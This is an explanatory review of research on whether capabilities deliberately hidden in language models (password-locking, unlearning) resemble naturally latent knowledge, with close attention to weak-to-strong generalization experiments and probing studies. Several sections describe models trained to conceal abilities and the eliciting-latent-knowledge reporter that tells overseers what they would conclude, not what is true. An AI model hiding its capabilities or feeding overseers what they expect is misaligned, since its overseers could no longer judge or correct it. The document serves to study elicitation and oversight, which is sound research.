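# Whether artificially suppressed capabilities resemble latent knowledge in weak-to-strong generalization

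## What is being compared, and why does it matter?

Capability elicitation means finding out how well an AI model can do a task, which may be much better than it does when simply asked. To test elicitation methods, researchers often take a model with some ability, train it to hide the ability, and see whether the method brings it back. Weak-to-strong generalization is a separate line of research in which a stronger model is trained on a weaker model's labels, as a stand-in for people who may have to train AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers hope the stronger model will use its own knowledge where the labels are wrong. If the model has that knowledge, it picked it up from its training data, and nobody trained the model to hide it. The question is how much a deliberately hidden ability has in common with this kind of knowledge, and so whether a method that recovers the first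 will also recover the second.

### How a model comes by its abilities

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its predictions depend on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training. The first and longest stage of training is pretraining. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months, exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples, and produces a "base model" that has broad information but is not specialized for a particular task.

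Developers then train the base model further. In supervised fine-tuning, they continue training it on a smaller set of prompts paired with the answers they want. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and the training rewards good ones and penalises bad ones. Supervised fine-tuning therefore needs someone who can supply the right answer, while reinforcement learning needs only a person or program that can recognise it.

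Researchers disagree about how much of a finished model's ability comes from these later stages. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the phrase "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model from 2024. The model completes it with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and an international convention on plant varieties. A model with further training names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. The base model already had the fact, and the later training changed what the model does with it. Lambert calls this the elicitation view of later training, but expects it to hold only for lighter training recipes, not for frontier models whose developers now spend heavily on reinforcement learning.

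That dispute rests on the difference between elicitation, which brings out what a model already has, and teaching, which adds what it lacks. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) explain in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* why this difference matters for safety. If a dangerous ability is already in a model, someone with little data and computing power may be able to bring it out. The barrier is higher and easier to predict if the ability has to come from new training.

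Two measurements come up constantly in this research. One is the log-probability of an answer, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives it, measured in nats. A probability of 1 has a log-probability of 0, one half is about −0.7, and one in a hundred is about −4.6. Each further nat down divides the probability by about 2.7. Log-probability can show differences that a right-or-wrong score misses. For example, two models may both answer incorrectly, but one may rank the right answer a close second while the other gives it a probability of one in a million (−13.8 nats). The loss that training is designed to reduce is the log-probability of the right answer with its sign reversed.

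The other measurement comes from a linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations. A probe is a simple classifier, essentially a weighted sum with a cut-off. A researcher trains it on these activations, without changing the model, to predict something of interest, such as whether a statement in the prompt is true. If the probe also succeeds on new prompts, the activations carry the information in a form that a weighted sum can read. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that information can be present without being linearly decodable, so a failed linear probe does not show that the information is missing.

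### A weak supervisor and a strong student

Developers steer today's AI assistants partly by having people judge their answers. This works as long as the judges can tell good answers from bad ones. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a team at OpenAI, asked what happens once they no longer can, for instance when a model writes a million lines of complicated code and nobody is able to say whether it is safe to run. Since the team could not yet study superhuman models directly, it moved the problem down a level. A small model plays the human and a larger model plays the superhuman system. The setup has three steps:

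1. Researchers fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct labels for some task. This is the weak supervisor. They then have it label examples it has not seen, and it gets some of them wrong.
2. They fine-tune a large pretrained model on those labels, mistakes included. This is the strong student.
3. They fine-tune the same large pretrained model afresh, this time on correct labels. Its score is the strong ceiling.

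The usual summary of the result is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60 per cent of test questions right, the student 70 per cent and the ceiling model 80 per cent. The student has gained 10 points out of a possible 20, so the PGR is 0.5. A student no better than its supervisor scores 0, one that reaches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor scores below 0. Because PGR is a ratio, it depends heavily on the size of the gap between supervisor and ceiling. If the ceiling were 72 per cent, the same student would have a PGR of 0.83. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 project by Wen, Qiu and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, treats weak-to-strong supervision as an open problem and still uses PGR to score progress on it.

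Why should a student ever do better than the labels it learns from? The obvious outcome is that it learns to copy the supervisor, errors and all. Burns and colleagues thought it could do better, because a strong pretrained model should already represent the things the supervisor is trying to convey. A model that can write complicated code, they reasoned, should intuitively also know whether the code does what the user wanted. On this view the supervisor need not teach the student anything new; it need only elicit "what the strong model already knows". ("Know" here is shorthand for information that the model's computations carry. It implies nothing about belief or awareness.)

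The strong ceiling may reflect more than the strong model's latent knowledge, because training on correct labels may also teach the model things it did not know. Burns and colleagues intuitively describe the ceiling as everything the strong model knows. However, Donoway and colleagues observe that accuracy can rise with more data whether the training elicits existing knowledge or teaches new knowledge. A PGR of 0.5 means that weak supervision closed half the gap, but it does not show where the improvement came from.

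### Having an ability and showing it

The standard vocabulary for hidden abilities comes from *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024). A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of ordinary prompts. It possesses the capability if it gives good answers to some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the capability. In the paper's example of translating single French words into English, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator but could not include a French–English dictionary, because the dictionary would supply the translations.

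These definitions make it much easier to prove that a model has an ability than to rule it out. One successful prompt is enough to prove it, but after any number of failures, a better prompt might still exist. The definitions also exclude abilities that no prompt can elicit but a little fine-tuning would, a gap that Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge. This gap matters a good deal for weak-to-strong generalization because the supervisor trains the student instead of only prompting it, so some of what a strong student draws on may not strictly count as a possessed capability. It is therefore useful to sort cases by what the model learned and what happened afterwards, as well as by what a prompt can elicit.

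A model expresses the fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia when it answers "Canberra" to a user who asks for the capital.

The fact is suppressed if the model learned it and developers then trained the model not to show it. They might train it to refuse questions about Australia, or to behave as if it had never read about the subject, which is the aim of unlearning. Or they might password-lock it, so that it gives the correct answer when a password is in the prompt and otherwise imitates a weaker model that answers "Sydney".

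The fact is naturally latent if the model learned it in training but fails to give it when asked, even though nobody trained it to hold anything back. Such a model might answer "Sydney", a common mistake among people and so presumably in the text they write. Yet when it continues a news story about a vote in the federal parliament, it puts the reporters in Canberra. Its weights connect the seat of government with the right city, but the model doesn't use that connection when asked directly.

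Finally, the fact is absent if the model never learned it. Researchers approximate this state with a never-taught model, which they train without the relevant examples or without the training signal from them. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) removed the training signal for, among other things, the capitals of countries. The sentences stayed in the text, but the model was not trained to predict the capitals' names. Such a model may still lean towards Canberra as the capital of Australia, because its training text mentions embassies and ministries there.

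Asked for the capital of Australia, the suppressed, latent and absent versions of the model may all say "Sydney". Ordinary prompts cannot distinguish them, so researchers use probes, log-probabilities and further training. By definition, a suppressed fact differs from a latent one only in the model's history, in that somebody set out to hide it. The weights contain no record of that intention, and whether the two histories leave different traces in them has to be tested.

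Researchers can deliberately create three of these four states. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, does so with invented people, each with a single fact attached, a city of birth. One model learns the facts. Another never sees those about a chosen group of people. A third learns them all and then unlearns those about that group while its lower layers stay frozen, so the facts must still be encoded there. Kaleem calls these models anchors because their internal state is known by construction, which lets researchers check a test against them. Natural latency has no anchor, and it is hard to see how it could have one, because a researcher who arranges for a model to hold a fact without showing it has hidden that fact artificially.

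Natural latency is also the subject of an older theoretical problem. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. A thief might swap the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the picture looks normal. To predict that picture correctly, the AI has to represent the tampering somewhere, but the people watching see only the picture. They could train a "reporter", an added part of the model that answers questions about the vault, on cases simple enough for them to judge. Two different reporters would pass that training. One translates what the predictor represents into human terms, and the other works out what a human would conclude from the video. They agree on every case that people can check but differ on the cases that matter, such as tampering that people can't see. If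 the human labels contain mistakes, training even favours the second reporter, because it reproduces the mistakes. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Burns and colleagues present their setup as a way to study problems of this kind by experiment, and a student that copies its weak supervisor's errors closely resembles the reporter that simulates a human.

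### The inference from suppressed to latent

Anyone who wants to test a method for bringing out latent knowledge soon runs short of test cases. Greenblatt and colleagues wrote in 2024 that only a few natural elicitation failures were known, too few for systematic study, and gave this as their reason for making artificial ones. To get from success on such models to a conclusion about weak supervisors, one has to reason roughly as follows:

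1. A test (an elicitation method, or a way of detecting knowledge inside a model) works on models with suppressed capabilities.
2. Suppressed capabilities resemble naturally latent knowledge in the respects on which the test depends.
3. So the test works where a weak supervisor trains a strong model.

Experimenters can establish the first premise one test at a time, since they hid the ability themselves and can measure its recovery. The second premise, that suppressed capabilities resemble naturally latent knowledge, remains open. Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons to doubt it. A simple internal rule can be enough to produce a password-locked model's failures, whereas natural failures may depend on context in far more complicated ways. Because the researchers trained the locked ability before hiding it, it may also be unusually salient, meaning that further training brings it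 out easily. And a locked model's poor answers may still include enough good attempts for reinforcement learning to reward, while the answers in a natural case might not.

Burns and colleagues also worry that superhuman knowledge in future models might be "more latent" and harder to elicit. Today's models learned from text in which people display human-level skill, but there would be no such text displaying superhuman skill.

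This suggests that natural cases are harder than artificial ones. One could argue that some are easier, because suppression trains a model against giving an answer, and a naturally latent fact has had no such training against it. Either way, suppressed and latent abilities may behave alike on one test and differently on another. A method that easily recovers suppressed abilities could miss latent ones, and a developer who relied on it would underestimate the model. A test of the model's internals could instead detect traces of the suppression itself, and would then find nothing in a model that nobody had tampered with. Supervisors of a superhuman model would have trouble noticing either failure, because they could not compute a PGR without correct labels.

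The conclusion also depends on an assumption missing from the numbered steps, that a strong student improves on its supervisor by using knowledge it already had. If the student instead learns the task from the weak labels, even a good test for latent knowledge is irrelevant.

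## What does a weak supervisor draw out of a strong model?

A strong student's accuracy does not show whether the model already knew the answers or learned the task from the weak labels. To find out, researchers have examined the student's activations, varied the kinds of mistakes in the labels, and compared students with more and less pretraining. Most of this work builds on the experiments that Burns and colleagues published in December 2023.

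### The founding experiment

Burns and colleagues took both supervisors and students from the GPT-4 family, a series of base models that share a design and pretraining data. The largest took about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest. A "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a small model from this series, not GPT-2 itself.

The experiments covered three kinds of task. The language tasks were 22 public datasets on ethics, common sense, sentiment and other subjects, converted into yes-or-no questions. In the chess puzzles, the model had to give the best next move. In reward modelling, it had to predict which of two chatbot replies a person had preferred, using data from OpenAI's training of ChatGPT.

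On the language tasks, plain fine-tuning on a GPT-2-level model's labels typically recovered about half of the gap between that model and GPT-4. With the smallest supervisors, it recovered about a quarter. In chess, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but could recover more than 40 per cent when supervisor and student were close in size. In reward modelling, students usually recovered about 10 per cent of the gap and almost never more than 20, which is discouraging because this task is the closest to how developers train assistants.

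Some of the chess students also did worse than the same model with no fine-tuning. The pretraining data included chess games, so the larger models could already choose good moves when shown a position, and training on a much weaker player's moves made them play worse. Nobody intended to hide the ability, but the procedure resembles password-locking without the password, since in both cases a strong model learns to copy a weaker one.

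Burns and colleagues got much better results on the language tasks by changing the training loss. Plain fine-tuning penalises the student whenever it departs from the supervisor's label. They added a second target, which is the student's own current answer rounded to a firm yes or no:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, supervisor's label) + α × CE(student, student's own rounded answer)

CE is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for giving the target answer a low probability. The weight α starts at zero and, for the largest students, rises to 0.75 over the first fifth of training. Suppose that after this point the supervisor labels a statement false with complete confidence, while the student leans towards true. Plain fine-tuning would push the student's probability of "true" towards 0, but the combined loss pushes it towards 0.75.

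With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25 per cent to nearly 80. The student's own predictions on these tasks must have been more accurate than the supervisor's labels, because strengthening them would otherwise have helped little. When supervisor and student were close in ability, the confidence loss helped little or did slight harm.

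### Signs that the student already knew

A short prompt could bring out these abilities in the largest models, which is a stronger reason to think the models already had them. On seven of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues put five correctly answered examples in the prompt and did not change the weights. For the largest models, this was competitive with fine-tuning on many of the tasks, though smaller models did poorly with the same prompts. Five examples can show a model what sort of answer is wanted, but they can hardly teach it science or ethics. By Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, then, the largest models had many of these capabilities before any supervisor trained them.

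The team also tried prompting the strong models with five examples labeled by the weak supervisor. For the largest models, this worked at least as well as plain fine-tuning on weak labels, although fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally worked better than prompting.

Burns and colleagues trained linear probes with correct labels on the strong base model's final activations. The probes averaged 72 per cent accuracy across a subset of the language tasks, while fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82 per cent. A weighted sum of the final activations therefore could not recover everything the model could do after fine-tuning.

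They then fine-tuned the strong model on the weak labels, mistakes included, and trained a new probe on the resulting activations, again with correct labels. This probe reached 78 per cent. Both probes were of the same kind and learned from the same kind of labels, so the difference came from the activations, which had been changed using only weak labels. Training on partly wrong answers had somehow made the right answers easier for a probe to read.

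The new probe also clearly outperformed the weakly trained student's answers, so the student's activations contained correct information that its outputs did not reflect. If fine-tuning had only taught the student to reproduce the supervisor's labels, we would expect its activations to sort questions by those labels, including the wrong ones. Burns and colleagues conclude that weak labels can make a concept more salient in the student even when its outputs still copy some of the supervisor's errors.

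The 78 per cent could also reflect what the model learned from the weak labels. These are mostly right, so a model that didn't already know the concept might learn it from them, and a probe would then find it. Ruling this out would require repeating the measurement on a model known to lack the concept. The prompting results make prior knowledge the more likely explanation for the largest models, but they don't show how much of the six-point rise came from it.

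In a further experiment on reward modelling, Burns and colleagues tried to raise salience by first training the strong model to predict the text of the conversations and replies, without telling it which replies people had preferred. Weak-to-strong training after this step recovered roughly 10 to 20 percentage points more of the gap. The ceiling model also got the extra step, so a higher ceiling does not explain the gain. However, some of the replies may have come from people or from stronger models, and the student could have learned something from those.

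### Mistakes that are hard to copy

The student might also do better than its supervisor because it is bad at copying the supervisor's mistakes. These mistakes can depend on quirks of the smaller model, and a larger student may struggle to reproduce them from limited data. If correct labels follow a simpler pattern, the student will learn that pattern and avoid repeating many of the mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with the supervisor's errors less often than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to learn them.

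To test how much this matters, the team built supervisors whose mistakes were easy or impossible to predict. They took one model's activations on science questions and trained weak supervisors that could use only some of those activations. The student could use all of them, so it could reproduce any supervisor exactly, and it barely improved on the supervisors. The team then made another set of labels with the same number of errors, but placed the errors at random. With the same information as before, the student did far better than these labels.

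They also made imitation trivially easy for the GPT-4-family models by adding a sentence to each question that gave the supervisor's verdict and asked the student what it thought. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 under plain fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The extra sentence removed none of the student's knowledge, but it made the labels easier to fit by copying the verdict, and the student learned to do that.

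So the two explanations are partly compatible. Fine-tuning tends to settle on whatever fits the labels most easily. The student's pretraining affects how easily the right concept fits them, and the pattern of the supervisor's mistakes affects how easily imitating the supervisor does. A student can therefore have all the knowledge it needs and still not improve on its supervisor if imitation is the easier fit.

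Burns and colleagues describe a disanalogy between their experiments and the supervision of future models, which they call imitation saliency. Their students had no particular training in predicting what small language models would say, whereas future models will have been trained extensively to predict what people say, including their mistakes. Future models may therefore find human supervisors much easier to imitate. Such imitation would produce the human-simulating reporter in Christiano and colleagues' vault problem. Password-locked models, which Greenblatt and colleagues also trained on weak demonstrations, may be closer to this future case in one respect, because the lock has already taught them to imitate a weaker model.

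Imitation also becomes more of a problem as training continues. With unlimited weak labels and enough training, the student should copy its supervisor perfectly and end with a PGR of zero. When the gap between the two models was large, accuracy often rose and then began to fall before the student finished one pass through the training data. Stopping at peak accuracy would have raised PGR on the language tasks by about 15 percentage points, but finding the peak requires the correct answers.

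Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, give a theoretical reason to expect problems with plain fine-tuning. They treat the strong model as a mixture of ways of answering and assume that the desired way is already among them. The weak supervisor answers in the desired way but gets details wrong. In one of their examples, the goal is to make a model talk like a pirate. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, the weak model, Falcon 7B, answers like a pirate but names John Wayne instead of Paul Newman.

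In this setting, they prove that a fine-tuned student keeps some of its supervisor's error. Holding the student closer to its original state makes it keep more of its original way of answering, and no compromise removes both problems. Their alternative is to put some weak examples in the strong model's prompt and have it write new labels. GPT-3.5 then answered like a pirate and gave the name Newman. The weak examples showed it how to speak, but the fact came from its own pretraining. This is a very clear case of elicitation, though it relies on the assumption that the strong model already has the right way of answering.

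Work since then has been less hopeful about this kind of relabelling. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) analyses three strategies, including plain weak training, and finds that none meets the paper's conditions for success. It proposes a procedure with better theoretical properties, but one that is impractical to run. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found experimentally that students often did worse than their supervisors under distribution shift, when a model faces data of a different kind from its training data. To address this, they used several weak supervisors and learned during training how much weight to give each. This method beat others by more than 30 per cent on the shifted tasks.

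### Knowledge that comes from the supervisor

Developers usually fine-tune the weak supervisor on correct labels for the task, so it may also have learned things that the strong student did not learn in pretraining. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tried to separate the transfer of such knowledge from elicitation. They tested 12 pairs of open models on 15 of the language tasks that Burns and colleagues had used, and trained the students with the confidence loss. The supervisors had 1 to 3 billion parameters and the students had 7 to 9 billion.

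For each pair, Goel and colleagues also fine-tuned the strong model on correct labels, to represent everything that elicitation could bring out. On test questions that this model got right and the supervisor got wrong, the student trained by the weak supervisor scored 71.9 per cent. They attribute these correct answers to elicitation. On questions that the supervisor got right and the model trained on correct labels got wrong, the student scored 42.2 per cent, and they attribute these correct answers to knowledge passed on by the supervisor.

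The second figure probably overstates the transfer. Each question has two options, so guessing would score 50 per cent. A strong model fine-tuned again on correct labels would also make somewhat different mistakes, and so get some of these questions right without a weak supervisor. However, independent evidence suggests that the supervisor does contribute. Students gained more on tasks where their original mistakes differed more from the supervisor's, and this relationship weakened but remained after Goel and colleagues controlled for the difference in accuracy between the two models.

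Their results also show that the PGR depends on how the ceiling is set. On average, the supervisors scored 79.2 per cent, the weakly trained students 82.5 and the students trained on correct labels 86.3, so the weakly trained students closed about 46 per cent of the gap. But this ceiling leaves out questions that the supervisor gets right and the correctly trained student gets wrong. Including them raises the ceiling to 89.2 per cent and reduces the share of the gap closed to about a third.

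### What pretraining has to supply

Another weakness of the language tasks as a test of latent knowledge is that the models may have seen similar questions and their answers in pretraining. Burns and colleagues think the pretraining data very likely contained simple science questions much like those in one of their datasets. They call this disanalogy pretraining leakage, and because of it, they worry that superhuman knowledge will be harder to elicit than the abilities they tested.

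To test a case without leakage, they turned to image models. DINO is a method that trains a model on pictures without any category labels. The weak supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which labelled 40,000 pictures and was right 56.6 per cent of the time on the test. The team trained linear probes on the activations of two DINO models with AlexNet's labels. The results were as follows:

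| Strong model | Student trained on AlexNet's labels | Ceiling with correct labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

The DINO weights stayed fixed, so training could only choose how to combine visual features from pretraining to match the categories AlexNet supplied. In that sense the experiment elicited something latent that no one had hidden, though it does not fit the usual definition of a possessed capability, because one can't prompt a DINO model to name an object.

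In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether strong students beat their weak supervisors at successive points in the students' pretraining. The students were 154 checkpoints (saved versions) of the language model Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, and the supervisors were models from the same two families with about a billion parameters. The task was to predict which chatbot replies people or AI judges had preferred for helpfulness or harmlessness. The earliest students, including roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints, failed to beat their supervisors. Later ones succeeded, and performance then levelled off with some fluctuation.

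These results are good evidence that pretraining matters for language models, because the design of the strong model stayed the same. They don't show whether pretraining stores the answers or builds general features that make the answers quick to learn. Yao and colleagues also found that the accuracy of a linear probe on each checkpoint closely predicted the checkpoint's later weak-to-strong performance, with an R² of about 0.90 for Pythia on harmlessness (1 would be perfect prediction). But their student was also a linear layer on top of a model with fixed weights. It differed from the probe mainly in the labels it was trained on, so much of the correlation may be due to this similarity.

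Their theory represents a task as a direction in a high-dimensional space, and pretraining as a search for the direction along which the data vary most. A student that starts from a random direction fails on sufficiently hard tasks, even with correct labels. A student that starts close enough to the right direction moves towards it until the supervisor's bias stops further progress.

Pretraining is not necessary in every mathematical model. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (October 2025) proves a weak-to-strong gain for a student whose weights start at random. The student's network can represent nonlinear patterns that the supervisor's cannot. Such a student has no latent knowledge to elicit, so outperforming a supervisor does not by itself prove that a model drew on latent knowledge. Yao and colleagues accept that such cases exist but argue that pretraining is the mechanism that matters in language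 models.

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, suppose that pretraining leaves the student with partial knowledge. They represent a prompt and its reply as a point x in a space of d dimensions. The correct reward for the reply is a sum over K tasks:

r*(x) = r₁(θ₁·x) + r₂(θ₂·x) + … + r_K(θ_K·x)

Each θ is a direction in the space, and θ·x measures how far x lies along it. To learn the feature for a task, a model has to find the right direction. They assume that the strong model can restrict its search to a smaller subspace that contains this direction, but still has to learn which direction within the subspace is correct. This is like knowing that a buried cable runs horizontally but not knowing its compass bearing. In their simulation, the full space has 1,024 dimensions and the subspace has 128.

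They also assume that the weak supervisor has already found the right direction, or very nearly. They assume that the training examples come from the strong model's own distribution and lie almost entirely in the right subspace. Finally, they assume that the strong model's neurons are already divided into groups, one for each task, and that the function that turns the target feature into a reward is symmetric, giving the same value for θ·x and −θ·x.

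Awano and Suzuki prove that, under these conditions, a fixed share of the neurons for the target task turn towards the correct direction. The number of examples needed grows roughly as s^(3/2), where s is the number of dimensions in the subspace, and depends on the size of the full space only through logarithmic factors. They also prove that the student keeps most of what it had learned about other tasks, if those tasks have enough neurons or little enough weight in the reward. In the simulation, suitable target neurons reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the correct direction, where 1 is perfect, while neurons for the other task stayed close to 1 on theirs.

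This result is narrower than the effect Burns and colleagues measured. Awano and Suzuki count the student as surpassing its supervisor because it learns the supervisor's task and keeps other abilities the supervisor never had. They don't prove that it outperforms the supervisor on the target task, and the supervisor's errors partly limit how accurately the student can find the direction. Their proof also leaves out the final layer, which turns features into a reward, so it covers what the network represents and not how accurate its answers are.

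Their paper describes the process as eliciting latent knowledge, but part of it looks more like teaching. Pretraining has greatly narrowed the search, but a random direction in a 128-dimensional subspace usually has an alignment of only about 0.09 with the correct one, so the supervisor still has to supply the direction. If real students are in this position, asking whether they already knew the answer is too crude, because they knew enough to learn it from a little supervision.

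### Eliciting knowledge without a supervisor

If a strong model already has the right concept, it may be possible to do without the weak labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had pretrained models label their own training data. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, looks for a set of labels that fit together according to the model. It scores each set as follows:

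score = α × (sum of the log-probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

Here α sets how much the first part counts. That part is high when the model can predict each label from the rest, which suggests that the labels follow a single idea. The second part penalises contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. Without it, the model could sometimes get a high score by giving every example the same label.

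The search typically starts with about eight randomly labeled examples. At each step, the method picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labeled examples, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps changes that improve the score, and occasionally keeps ones that don't, to avoid getting stuck early. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

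They tested Llama 3.1 models on four tasks, with these results:

| Task | Accuracy with the model's own labels | Accuracy with outside labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Judging answers to questions about common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) |
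| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

On the first three tasks, the same models often did no better than guessing with only a carefully designed prompt. On the blog posts, human annotators scored about 60 per cent, so the method brought out an ability that people could not have supplied through their own labels. Wen and colleagues could not check whether Llama's pretraining data contained the public test questions, but they got similar results when they used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, with data that they say was certainly not in its pretraining. On average, the assistant matched one trained with production-quality human labels, although it did worse on mathematics and coding.

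Wen and colleagues also compared the model's labels with randomly corrupted labels of equal accuracy. Examples with the model's own labels worked better in every case, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much a set of labels will bring out of a model. Wen and colleagues suspect that the model's labels worked better because they agreed with its own understanding of the task, even where that understanding was wrong. Burns and colleagues, by comparison, found that random errors do less damage than errors the student can easily imitate.

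The theoretical paper *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (January 2026) explains such methods as a form of regularisation, a preference for simple solutions that keeps a model from fitting its data too closely. Here, a set of answers is simple if the pretrained model assigns it a high probability as a whole. This preference helps when the correct answers are also the most probable ones, but otherwise it leads to wrong answers.

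Wen and colleagues designed a task to show this. They invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model which of two poems was better. The method did no better than chance. Llama 70B can surely recognise the word "sun", but it had no way to infer that this was the researchers' criterion. A few labels would have been enough to identify it, even if some of them were wrong. A weak supervisor can thus be useful without adding any knowledge of the subject, by indicating which of the model's concepts the task calls for.

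Truth is not always the most salient concept either. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B political statements and asked which were factually correct. Almost every method they tried sorted the statements by political leaning instead. Probes trained with correct labels on an easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers, did this too. In a separate test on mathematics problems, they added a remark that someone agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, and most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by no more than 5 points, and changing the tense by no more than 2, perhaps because those features are less salient.

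Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong training, and a supervisor's labels could in principle teach the student to track truth rather than political leaning. Whether they do depends on which statements the supervisor mislabels. If it too often marks one party's statements as false, political leaning will fit many of its labels, and the student may learn to track political leaning instead, even if it could have told which statements were true.

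## What does unexpressed knowledge look like when nobody hid it?

In weak-to-strong experiments, evidence of latent knowledge comes mostly from how a student model changes during training. Other researchers have looked for such knowledge more directly, either by comparing a model's answers with its activations or by building small models and controlling all of their training data, so they know what the models had the chance to learn. Nobody trained these models to hide anything, but they all fail to show some of what they learned.

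### Right answers that a model never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether language models hold more facts than their answers show. For this they needed a measure of knowledge that applies to both outputs and activations. They collect many plausible answers to a question, some right and some wrong, and use a scoring method to give each answer a number. The model's knowledge of the fact, according to that method, is:

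K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer)

A K of 1 means that every right answer beats every wrong one.

External scoring methods use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability that it produces the answer or the probability that it calls the answer correct when asked to check it. The internal method is a linear probe on the model's activations as it processes the question and answer together. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge if the internal method gives a clearly higher K than every external one.

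The study tested Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The roughly 1,700 questions asked who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which label represents a musician. For each question, the study drew 1,000 answers from the model and added the right answer by hand if the model had not produced it. It trained the probe on 2,000 other questions, so the training labels could not teach the probe the facts in the test.

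The probe beat every external method for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, its K was 40 per cent higher than the best external method's, but the difference was 57 per cent for Gemma and only 14 per cent for Llama.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus, but BMW also makes an engine called the B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76, "Volvo" 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" almost nothing. There were two right answers and four wrong ones, which made eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The probability of producing each answer ranked three pairs correctly, Gemma's own checking ranked five, and the probe ranked all eight.

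Gemma never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, though it did produce "Volvo". On 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. Yet in 9 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. In 7.2 per cent of questions, the model also gave that answer a probability below 1 per cent.

Such knowledge is hard to use. The models' default answers were right 21.2 per cent of the time, and choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised this only to 23.7 per cent. When the researchers added the right answer to the sampled answers wherever it was missing, this rose to 32 per cent.

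### Facts that fine-tuning cannot reach

*Inside-Out* does not explain why the models fail to produce these answers, but an earlier experiment shows one way this can happen. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small language models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave six facts, including birth date, university and employer. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and correct answers about half of the people, and tested them on the other half.

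The models had memorised the biographies almost perfectly. Given the text up to a fact, they predicted its first token more than 99 per cent of the time. But when each person had only one biography, with the facts always in the same order, the fine-tuned model answered 9.7 per cent of the test questions correctly. Most of its correct answers were birth dates, which came straight after the name. A model with more than five times as many parameters also failed, after 1,350 passes through the biographies.

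More varied biographies made a very large difference:

| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, with the facts in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five, in different words but the same order | 41% |
| Five, in the same words but shuffled | 70% |
| Five, in different words and shuffled | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes at several points in the biographies. With one biography per person, a probe for the employer was about 2 per cent accurate until just before the employer appeared in the text, when it became almost perfect. The model had learned to predict the employer from the preceding facts, roughly as if it had learned that the person born on 2 October 1996 who studied communications at MIT works at Meta. It had not linked the employer to the person's name, which is all a question supplies. With five varied and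 shuffled biographies per person, the probe was almost perfect from the name onwards.

A failed linear probe does not prove that information is missing, but in this case the probes did not improve significantly even with small changes to the model's main layers.

This case matters for weak-to-strong generalization because the fine-tuning labels were all correct. The strong ceiling also comes from fine-tuning on correct labels, so it would leave out most of these facts. A student could have a PGR of 1 and still show very little of what the model had memorised.

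The model arguably possesses the facts under Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, because the biography, cut off just before the employer is named, is a prompt that does not contain the answer. But only someone who already has the biography can write that prompt.

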